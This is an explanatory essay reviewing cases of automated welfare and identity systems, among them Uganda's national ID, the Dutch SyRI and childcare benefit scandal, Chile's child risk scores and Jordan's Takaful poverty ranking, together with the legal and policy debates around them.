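ISER, Unwanted Witness and a health policy group sued the government on 25 April 2022, according to Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another*. In a statement from Unwanted Witness, the claimants said they wanted officials to accept other proof of identity for pensions and public health care. They did not ask for an end to the national ID. In March 2023 the court admitted Philip Alston, the former UN expert whose work had led to the NYU project, as a "friend of the court", an outside adviser on the law. His brief set out Uganda's duties under international human rights law, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2023) reported.

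The government replied that without a reliable check on age, people who did not qualify would take money from those who did. The ID authority added that it had 117 offices across the country. In the government's sworn statement, Kasaija said that people of any age could register and that there was "no evidence" that the register excluded older people, according to the Daily Monitor's *AG asks court to dismiss petition against use of national IDs*. Kasaija later counted 43,000 complaints. A pension with an age limit does need some test of age, but guesswork that records a mother as ten years younger than her son must also have recorded some people as older than they are, so it does not protect the budget properly either.

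The High Court ruled in June 2025. According to a law student writing in The Observer, Justice Boniface Wamala accepted that officials' "misfeasance" (improper conduct of their duties) had excluded people who qualified, but he ordered no reforms. *The Ghost in the Machine*, an article published by GlobalSouth.AI, adds that the court did not regard Ndaga Muntu as a "digital ID system" because it works mainly offline. If that account is right, the court overlooked that a database determines who goes on the pension list, even though the card may be offline.

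A national renewal of the cards began in May 2025 and gave the government a chance to correct old birthdates. By September 2026 the ID authority had printed 15.4 million new cards and handed out about 10 million, according to The Observer's *NIRA stuck with 5.4 million uncollected national IDs* (2026). Another six million people had yet to renew, and an estimated 10.9 million were not on the register. The authority, which had 201 permanent staff who dealt with the public, blamed the delays on staffing. One member of parliament, who had struggled to collect his own card, suspected inefficiency. The pension programme has started testing payment by mobile phone, which could spare frail people the journey to a payment point but would not help anyone whose birthdate is wrong.

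### Testing technology on migrants in Europe and Singapore

In October 2021, Petra Molnar argued that governments try out new technology on people who have little power to object. Migrants have fewer rights than citizens, officials have wide discretion over asylum claims, and people in refugee camps can rarely take an agency to court. Monamie Bhadra Haines made much the same argument about Singapore in February 2022. The argument also fits the first trials of Australia's Cashless Debit Card.

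Molnar's best-known example was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded pilot in which an animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software searched their faces for what the developers called "biomarkers of deceit". The developers reported about 76% accuracy in a small laboratory test. Even if that figure held at a real border, the tool would be nearly useless. If 10 of every 1,000 travellers lied, it would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about 238 honest people.

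The developers answered that iBorderCtrl was only research, that the participants were volunteers and that a human guard would always decide. The project ended in 2019, and the EU did not put the tool into regular use. Because its participants were volunteers, iBorderCtrl is a weaker example of testing on powerless people than the drones and motion sensors used to monitor people in refugee camps, who cannot opt out.

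The history of fingerprinting supports Molnar better. The EU began collecting asylum seekers' fingerprints in a central database in 2003, added visa applicants from 2011, and in October 2025 started to register the faces and fingerprints of most other short-stay visitors from outside the EU.

The EU's 2024 AI Act allows lie detectors at borders but classes them as "high-risk", along with AI that assesses the risk a traveller poses or helps to examine asylum claims. Developers must test and document these systems and provide for human oversight, and border agencies must register their use in a non-public part of the EU's database. The same law bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A border agency may therefore use a kind of tool on an asylum seeker that it could not normally use on its own staff. The high-risk rules were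 due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Immigration offices far from any border also use automation. One of the project's posts covered the UK, where in August 2020 the Home Office dropped an algorithm for sorting visa applications after campaigners challenged its use of nationality.

Haines spoke about the migrant workers, mostly from South and Southeast Asia, who do much of Singapore's manual labour. Many live in crowded dormitories on the edge of the city, where cameras and biometric sensors monitored them long before the pandemic. In 2020 the government required them to use several new phone apps, which recorded their temperature and oxygen levels, traced their contacts and linked this information to their work permits. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, citizens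 never had to use some of these apps, and contact tracing became compulsory for the wider public only later.

The government had a strong medical reason to start contact tracing in the dormitories, where nearly half of the residents had caught the virus by the end of 2020, while there were few cases elsewhere in the city. But this answers only part of Haines's complaint. The virus spread so fast partly because the rooms were crowded, which no app could fix, and workers remained under tight movement restrictions long after other residents could go out freely. The main contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, shut down in 2023, but the dormitories and the wider "smart city" programme continue.

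### Choosing recipients in Colombia

Joan López's interview in November 2021 was about how Colombia's government identified people to pay before they asked. Nineteen social programmes used SISBEN, a national system for ranking households by poverty, to decide whom to help. Interviewers visited homes and recorded details such as water supply, sanitation, schooling and work. A fairly simple formula turned the answers into a score, and each programme set its own cut-off.

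In 2016 the National Planning Department, which runs SISBEN, decided to change the score so that it estimates how much a household is able to earn. Take two families in similar houses with running water, one headed by a nurse and the other by a street vendor who left school at 12. The old method would have rated them much alike, while the new one would expect the nurse to earn more and rank her family as less poor. This kind of formula, called a proxy means test, is attractive in a country where basic services have spread faster than decent wages, but it still treats a nurse who has just lost her job as able to earn.

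In the recap, the SISBEN scale runs from 1 to 100, but the bottom is 0. The older scores ran from 0 to 100. Since 2021, SISBEN has instead sorted households into lettered groups, from A (extreme poverty) to D (neither poor nor at risk of poverty).

When the pandemic came, the government used this system for a new monthly payment, Ingreso Solidario ("solidarity income"). Officials started with households already recorded in SISBEN and removed those that other programmes covered. They then compared the interview answers with 34 public and private databases, including records from the credit agencies Experian and TransUnion, and excluded households that seemed too well off. The government paid the remaining households automatically, without requiring them to fill in a form or meet any conditions.

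The recap says the scheme paid 2.9 million people in two weeks. Official figures are for households, so the scheme reached several times as many people. Payment was slower than the recap suggests, because the first payments in April 2020 went mainly to families with bank accounts and others waited longer, but it was still remarkably fast. An application process would have taken time to build, and many of the poorest families would have struggled to use it, as Universal Credit claimants did.

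Researchers working with the Inter-American Development Bank compared households just inside the cut-off with similar ones just outside it, and found that the payments raised incomes and spending on food. This method works well for measuring the effect on households near the cut-off, but it cannot show how many poor households the databases missed. A family that SISBEN had never interviewed had little chance of being selected.

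López objected mainly to the lack of debate about who should get the money. Nobody applied, so nobody received a refusal they could appeal, and the formula behind the scores was secret. He said people who were paid felt they had won a lottery and saw the money as a gift, when it should have been theirs by right. He thought the government had done this deliberately to "avoid having political discussions about who should be eligible".

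The government argued that if people knew the formula they would cheat, and that the cost could set off an economic crisis. The second claim is hard to take seriously, but good evidence supports the first. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover showed in 2011 that after local officials learned an earlier SISBEN formula, a suspicious number of scores landed just below the cut-off. That is a reason to keep the exact weights from interviewers and mayors, but not to stop a family from seeing its own data or learning which database ruled it out. An independent auditor could also examine the formula without publishing it. The project also published a post about a similar imbalance in Bolsa Família, Brazil's cash programme for poor families, where the state sees much more of recipients than they see of it.

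Ingreso Solidario ended in December 2022, and a new government replaced it with Renta Ciudadana. SISBEN remained in use after that, although a 2023 law provided for a universal income register to replace it in selecting who gets subsidies.

### Risk scores for children in Chile

Chile's Childhood Alert System, which Paz Peña discussed in March 2022, predicted which children would come to harm. More than a thousand children had died in privately run care homes between 2005 and 2016, and President Sebastián Piñera promised reform when he took office in 2018. His government set up local childhood offices and commissioned software to identify which children they should help first. The software was only loosely related to the care-home deaths, since it assessed danger to children in their families.

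Researchers at Auckland University of Technology and Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez used existing government records to build a model that scored children's risk of abuse, dropping out of school and other harm. The records covered the benefits a family received, the parents' education, and the neighbourhood's burglary rate, unemployment and share of single parents.

Most of these records came from public programmes. The model therefore had plenty of data on a poor family that used a public clinic and claimed benefits, but it might have almost none on an equally violent family with a good income that paid for a private clinic and school. The developers acknowledged in their final report that the tool had "reduced capability for identifying children at high risk from a higher socioeconomic level". The recap says that the tool completely ignores wealthier groups. That is too strong, because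 Chile's social registry covers well over half of the population, but the bias clearly runs in the direction Peña described.

A second bias may come from the records of child protection services. If social workers have investigated Indigenous families or young mothers more readily than others, the model will rate such families as more dangerous, and its scores will send social workers back to them. The developers dismissed this concern, writing that such worries came from countries like the United States and that in Chile "we frankly don't see similar concerns about race". Peña found this hard to understand in a country where Indigenous people have the highest poverty rates. The developers also expected Chileans to accept the tool more easily because they were used to the state processing their data to target benefits, but being used to this does not mean that they consent to predictions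 about their children.

A better defence of the system is that a local office with too few social workers has to choose between families somehow, and its usual sources, such as calls from neighbours and teachers, are also biased. A mistakenly high score does little damage if it leads to a nursery place or a parenting course. The case for the tool therefore depends heavily on how officials use the scores, which the recap barely covers.

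Peña and her hosts pointed to three places that had abandoned similar tools:

| Place | What happened |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | In 2015 a minister stopped a planned trial, reportedly writing "These are children, not lab rats" |
| Illinois | The child welfare agency dropped a tool that gave hundreds of children a 100% chance of injury and missed children who then died |
| Hackney, London | The council dropped a system for listing the 20 families in most urgent need because it had "not realized the expected benefits" |

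These failures had different causes. The objection to the New Zealand trial was that it would have scored newborn babies and then left children in danger to see whether the predictions came true. The Illinois tool made predictions with certainty about hundreds of children, which no well-calibrated model would do. These failures don't prove that Chile's model was inaccurate, but they were good reason to test it thoroughly before using it.

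The New Zealand case is the most relevant, because some of the same researchers went on to work in Chile. Peña argued that tools rejected by richer countries spread to poorer ones, where companies and researchers expect less resistance. The team's work in the United States complicates that argument, because Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used its model to screen reports of child abuse since 2016, despite fierce criticism. In a 2020 study, the developers and their colleagues found that children with high scores there were more likely to be treated in hospital for injuries, which suggests that the scores reflect some real danger as well as official suspicion. It is unclear how many of Chile's local childhood offices still use the alert scores in 2026.

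## Fraud detection, cashless payment, AI law and poverty ranking: June 2022 to November 2023

### SyRI in the Netherlands

Dutch officials used risk scores to decide which benefit claimants to investigate, whereas Chile's government wanted them to bring help to children sooner. The interview on 9 June 2022 covered two Dutch systems, the fraud detector SyRI (System Risk Indication) and a risk model for childcare benefit. The guests were Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva of Amnesty International, who replaced her colleague Merel Koning, and Tijmen Wisman, chairman of a civil rights group that had helped take SyRI to court.

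A SyRI project began when a city and other authorities asked the social affairs minister for permission to examine an area, usually a "problem neighbourhood". The agencies pooled up to 17 categories of data on the residents, including work, taxes, benefits and health insurance. A private foundation replaced the names with codes and ran the data through a secret risk model. The ministry then removed obvious errors and sent the names of high-risk people to the agencies, which could investigate them. The names stayed in a register for two years. Nobody told the people on it, though they could ask to see their entries.

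An earlier pilot illustrates what a risk indicator might be. Officials compared benefit records with water bills, because a claimant whose flat used hardly any water might be living with a partner while drawing the higher rate for single people. A long hospital stay could also explain such low use. At a court hearing in October 2019, the state's lawyer warned that claimants who knew about this indicator might leave their taps running. Some people in the courtroom snickered, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice reported.

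The state described SyRI as a modest tool that compared records agencies already held, used fixed indicators and did not learn from data. A flag could start an investigation, but nobody could lose a benefit because of a flag alone. When the judges asked why SyRI was used in poor areas, the state's lawyer admitted that officials usually had no specific evidence of more fraud there. They chose those areas because more people there received benefits. That is a reason to expect more benefit fraud in total, but not to suspect any one claimant more. In June 2019 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that SyRI had not yet uncovered any fraud.

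Privacy groups and two well-known writers had started the case in 2018 as a fairly ordinary privacy complaint. The country's largest trade union joined later that year and campaigned against SyRI in two poor neighbourhoods of Rotterdam. The brief that the NYU project prepared with Philip Alston added arguments about discrimination and the right to social security. Van Veen, writing for OpenGlobalRights, gave this combination much of the credit for the result. He was not a neutral judge, since the brief was his own project's work, but the court did refer to it when discussing discrimination.

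On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fraud detection was a "pressing social need". According to HIIG, a Berlin internet and society research institute, they also agreed that the state should use new technology for it. But the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy, mainly because neither the public nor the court could examine the model. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. It did not find that this had happened, and would have had difficulty checking without access to the model.

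The state did not appeal. The ruling ended SyRI, but a government could read it as permission to build a similar system with better safeguards. Rachovitsa and Johann were more doubtful, arguing in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI* that digital welfare systems are likely to fall short of basic legal requirements and protections against arbitrary decisions.

### The childcare benefit scandal

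Fraud detection in childcare benefit did far more damage. Parents paid for private daycare and claimed part of the cost back from the tax authority. In 2013, after press reports of benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs, the government gave the authority more money on condition that it reduce fraud. The authority then introduced a model that scored claims for risk, and officials checked those with high scores. One input was whether the parent had Dutch nationality. *Hollow rights victories?*, a 2022 OpenGlobalRights post from the NYU project, recounts that the model disproportionately flagged parents without it.

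A high score could get a family's claim stopped and checked, but the recovery rules turned small errors into ruinous debts. Suppose daycare cost €12,000 a year, of which the state paid €10,000 and the mother €2,000. If she could prove she had paid only €1,800 of her share, the authority could demand the entire €10,000 back. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A family with several children in daycare for several years could end up owing more than €100,000.

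Officials added to the harm by sometimes stopping payments to every parent who used a childcare agency suspected of fraud, without first examining each case. They also refused normal repayment plans to parents whom they had labelled, often on thin evidence, as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. Many victims were caught up in the investigations of whole agencies, so the model was not the only cause of the scandal. It directed more checks at immigrants, in a system where a check could bankrupt a family. Under milder rules, a wrongly flagged family would mostly have faced paperwork and a late payment.

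Tens of thousands of families were affected, most of them from immigrant backgrounds. Couples separated, and some parents died by suicide. A parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

### Why Dutch fraud scoring survived

The hosts wanted to know how such systems "persist despite court rulings and political backlash", in the words of NYU Law's event description. *Hollow rights victories?* attributes their persistence to politics. After the resignation, the same parties formed the next government under the same prime minister, and politicians still treated poor people and immigrants as suspects. By contrast, Van Veen noted, comparable systems for detecting tax fraud among people with middle and higher incomes had met fierce opposition and soon ended.

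This explains the government's priorities well, but it leaves out that the SyRI judgment struck down only one law, and dozens of agencies and cities were free to score people under others. In 2023 journalists revealed that DUO, the agency that pays student grants, had used risk scores since 2012 to choose which students to investigate. Students who live away from home get a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find those who claimed it while living with their parents. It gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents' address. DUO did not use nationality or ethnicity as inputs, yet it checked students with an immigrant background far more often. Removing nationality from the childcare model would therefore not necessarily have made that model fair. In 2024 the government apologised for DUO's checks and set aside €61 million to repay more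 than 10,000 students.

Amsterdam tried to do better with a model for checking welfare applications, which it tested for bias and opened to outside criticism. In a 2023 pilot, the model still wrongly flagged some groups more than others and was no better than the caseworkers, so the city dropped it instead of using it more widely.

The law that critics called "Super-SyRI" passed the Senate in June 2024 and took effect in 2025. It lets public bodies, and in some cases private ones, pool data in four partnerships, which deal mainly with financial and organised crime and with people who have complex care and safety problems. It allows a broader range of data than SyRI did but does not directly replace it for checking benefits. The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022. *Hollow rights victories?* had welcomed plans for a compulsory register, but at first agencies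 could choose what to enter.

Compensation has been slow. Each parent recognised as a victim gets at least €30,000. About 70,000 people applied, and by late 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them, many of whom were still waiting for a decision on further damages.

### Paying without cash in Sweden

The Swedish episode was about people who have money but cannot easily spend it. The guest was probably Lena Halldenius or Moa Petersén, who ran Lund University's project on cash and human rights from 2021 to 2023. A 2023 opinion piece from the project, published in Aftonbladet, argued that the cashless society hurts the poorest.

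Swedish shops can generally refuse cash, because the law lets buyer and seller agree on how to pay. The popular payment app Swish requires a bank account, a phone and an electronic ID, which people usually get from their bank. A homeless man with cash but no bank account may be unable to buy a bus ticket. Many people who depend on cash do so because of poverty or disability, according to Lund University (2023). One person told Petersén and Halldenius, "I feel that human beings have disappeared," and they found that some people who depend on cash could not even pay their bills without help.

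Digital payment is convenient for most Swedes, and shops that hold little cash are less attractive to robbers. But people without an account don't get that convenience, and they have fewer places to spend cash each year.

Since 2021 the law has required the largest banks to provide places where people can withdraw cash and businesses can deposit it. The central bank has also called for a law that would make sellers of essentials such as food and medicine accept cash. The main motive is fear of war, cyberattacks and power cuts. In a brochure sent to every household in November 2024, the government advised people to keep some cash at home. A duty to accept cash for food would also help poor people, but they would still need a way to pay rent and electricity bills.

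### Two AI bills in Brazil

On 25 May 2023 Mariana Valente discussed how Brazil should regulate artificial intelligence. In 2021 the lower house had approved a short bill, Bill 21/20, without public hearings. It treated regulation as an exception and left each sector to its own regulator, so the health agency, for example, would deal with AI in hospitals. It set no specific duties or penalties for companies. Other laws already gave some protection. A consumer group had used consumer law against a company running a São Paulo metro line, and the company was fined 500,000 reais for collecting passengers' biometric data for advertising without their informed consent. Critics feared that the bill would weaken such protection.

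In April 2022 the Senate appointed a Commission of Jurists, including Valente, to write a replacement for Bill 21/20 instead of voting on it. The commission held hearings and took written proposals, though critics objected to its lack of racial and regional diversity. Its draft borrowed risk tiers from the EU's AI Act, so a system for deciding on benefits would face stricter duties than a spam filter. It also gave people individual and collective rights that applied to AI systems in every tier.

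An algorithm assessed applications for Brazil's pandemic aid and turned down many people in need because of incorrect data, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. Bill 21/20 would have given them no new remedy. The jurists' draft would have let them ask for an explanation, challenge the decision and seek a human review. It would also have placed extra duties on public bodies and suspended police use of facial recognition in public until a specific law allowed it. The commission did not propose a complete ban, although more than 90% of the people arrested with the help of that technology had been Black.

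The president of the Senate introduced the draft as a bill in May 2023. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. It kept some rights for everyone, such as protection from discrimination, but limited the rights to explanation, challenge and human review to people affected by high-risk systems. A special committee of the lower house took up the bill in 2025 but did not finish its work on it that year.

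### How Takaful ranks the poor in Jordan

The series ended on 28 November 2023 with Hiba Zayadin, who discussed Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023). The report examined Takaful, a cash programme that Jordan launched in 2019 with World Bank support. The government was raising taxes and ending fuel subsidies at the time, and part of the Bank's lending was meant to soften the effect on poor households.

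The head of a household applies through an online form, and the National Aid Fund, the agency that runs Takaful, combines the answers with records from 37 government bodies. The fund first removes households that do not meet basic conditions, such as having an applicant who is a citizen and being below the official poverty line. Owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) automatically disqualifies a household.

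The fund then ranks the remaining applicants. Like Colombia's SISBEN, Takaful uses a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's income and wealth from 57 indicators, including electricity and water use, housing, family size, illness and livestock. If the family has declared a higher income, the fund uses that figure instead. Places go to the poorest households first, until none are left. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. Those chosen get between 40 and 136 dinars a month, depending mainly on family size and circumstances such as disability.

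The fund keeps the weights secret, so the ones in this example are invented. Five families, each with five people, are below the poverty line, and the fund has money for three of them. The formula starts at 150 dinars a month and adds 20 for every 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 40 for an old car. It subtracts 30 if a woman heads the household and 50 if the family lives in a tin shelter.

| Family | Real monthly income (dinars) | What the records show | Estimated income (dinars) | Paid? |
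|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170 | Tin shelter, 100 kWh | 120 | Yes |
| B | 190 | Leaky flat, 550 kWh, old car | 300 | No |
| C | 230 | Flat, 250 kWh, headed by a woman | 170 | Yes |
| D | 260 | Flat, 200 kWh | 190 | Yes |
| E | 300 | Flat, 300 kWh | 210 | No |

Family B is the second poorest but ranks as the best off. It uses a lot of electricity because heat escapes through the walls, and it needs the car to fetch water. If it sold the car, its estimate would still be 260 dinars. It would also have to cut its electricity use to 150 kilowatt-hours to get the estimate down to 180 and take D's place.

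Both problems occur in Jordan. A 2020 study in Amman found that almost three-quarters of the low- and middle-income households it surveyed had poorly insulated homes. Nearly everyone Human Rights Watch asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300. In the southern village of al-Burbaita, a woman called Mariam said the car her family used for carrying water had "destroyed" them, because she believed it was the reason they had lost their payments.

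The form and the rules cause other errors. Abdelhameed, who worked in a coffee shop, earned 250 dinars a month and had expenses of 460. His siblings abroad sometimes covered part of the difference. The form would not accept a gap that large, so he reported lower expenses. A Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and four children counts as a household of one, because the formula counts only citizens and she cannot pass her citizenship on to them. Human Rights Watch spoke to 45 people who had applied for Takaful or similar support, too few to calculate an error rate, and the fund had not published one.

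### Targeted or universal benefits

Zayadin argued that even a technically perfect algorithm does harm if the policy behind it is wrong, and that Jordan should stop trying to rank the poor. Human Rights Watch wanted everyone, whatever their income, to receive benefits at the stages of life when people are most likely to need them. A child benefit, for instance, might require only a birth certificate, which would remove most of the data collection and the arguments over cars.

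The World Bank replied that Takaful was among the "most redistributive and cost-effective" programmes in Jordan and a step towards social protection for all. It said that 99.7% of its $1 billion pandemic project went directly to recipients. The fund said that, apart from the automatic exclusions, no single indicator could rule a family out, and that people could get help with applications at 68 branches and 290 registration centres. It also defended the limit on declared expenses, because many applicants had reported high spending and no income. Some were surely hiding income, but others may have been living on credit and gifts, as Abdelhameed partly was.

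Much of the dispute is about the budget. The fund's cash programme had 240 million dinars in 2023 and reached 220,000 households, according to the World Bank. That is about 90 dinars a month per household. Divided equally among Jordan's roughly 1.6 million citizen households, the same money would come to 12 or 13 dinars a month. Family B would gain a little, and families A and C would lose most of what they now get.

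Economists have tested this trade-off with household surveys. In 2018 Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken compared targeted and universal payments on the same budget in Indonesia and Peru. Targeting with a proxy means test improved welfare considerably more, despite its errors, because the poor families it reached got much larger payments. But in the same year Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle found that proxy means tests missed many poor people in nine African countries, and that equal payments to everyone reduced poverty about as much. Even with a budget that would have ended poverty if officials had known everyone's true income, no method they tested cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter.

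Where most people are poor, the state saves little by leaving out the rest. Jordan is probably closer to Peru, since its official poverty rate was 24% in early 2022 and its records are fairly good. On a fixed budget, targeting is therefore likely to do more for its poorest families. But Human Rights Watch was asking for a larger budget. It cited an estimate of 280 million dinars, under 1% of GDP, for the first year of modest benefits for children, older people and people with disabilities. The interview recap also says that universal protection could cost under 1% of GDP, but omits that the estimate rises to slightly above 2% by 2035.

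Supporters of universal benefits answer the objection about cost by arguing that voters pay more willingly for benefits they might receive themselves. The sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme found in 1998 that rich countries with broad benefits redistributed more than those that concentrated benefits on the poor, largely because they spent more. Later studies found a weaker link, and it is uncertain whether the pattern would hold in Jordan, where the government was borrowing from the World Bank to pay for Takaful.

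After complaints that payments seemed arbitrary, the fund stopped using Takaful's ranking to set payment amounts and now uses it only to choose recipients. The cash programme served 220,000 households in 2023, up from 97,000 in 2018. A data protection law took effect in March 2024, after a decade of debate, and gave applicants legal rights over the records the fund collects about them.
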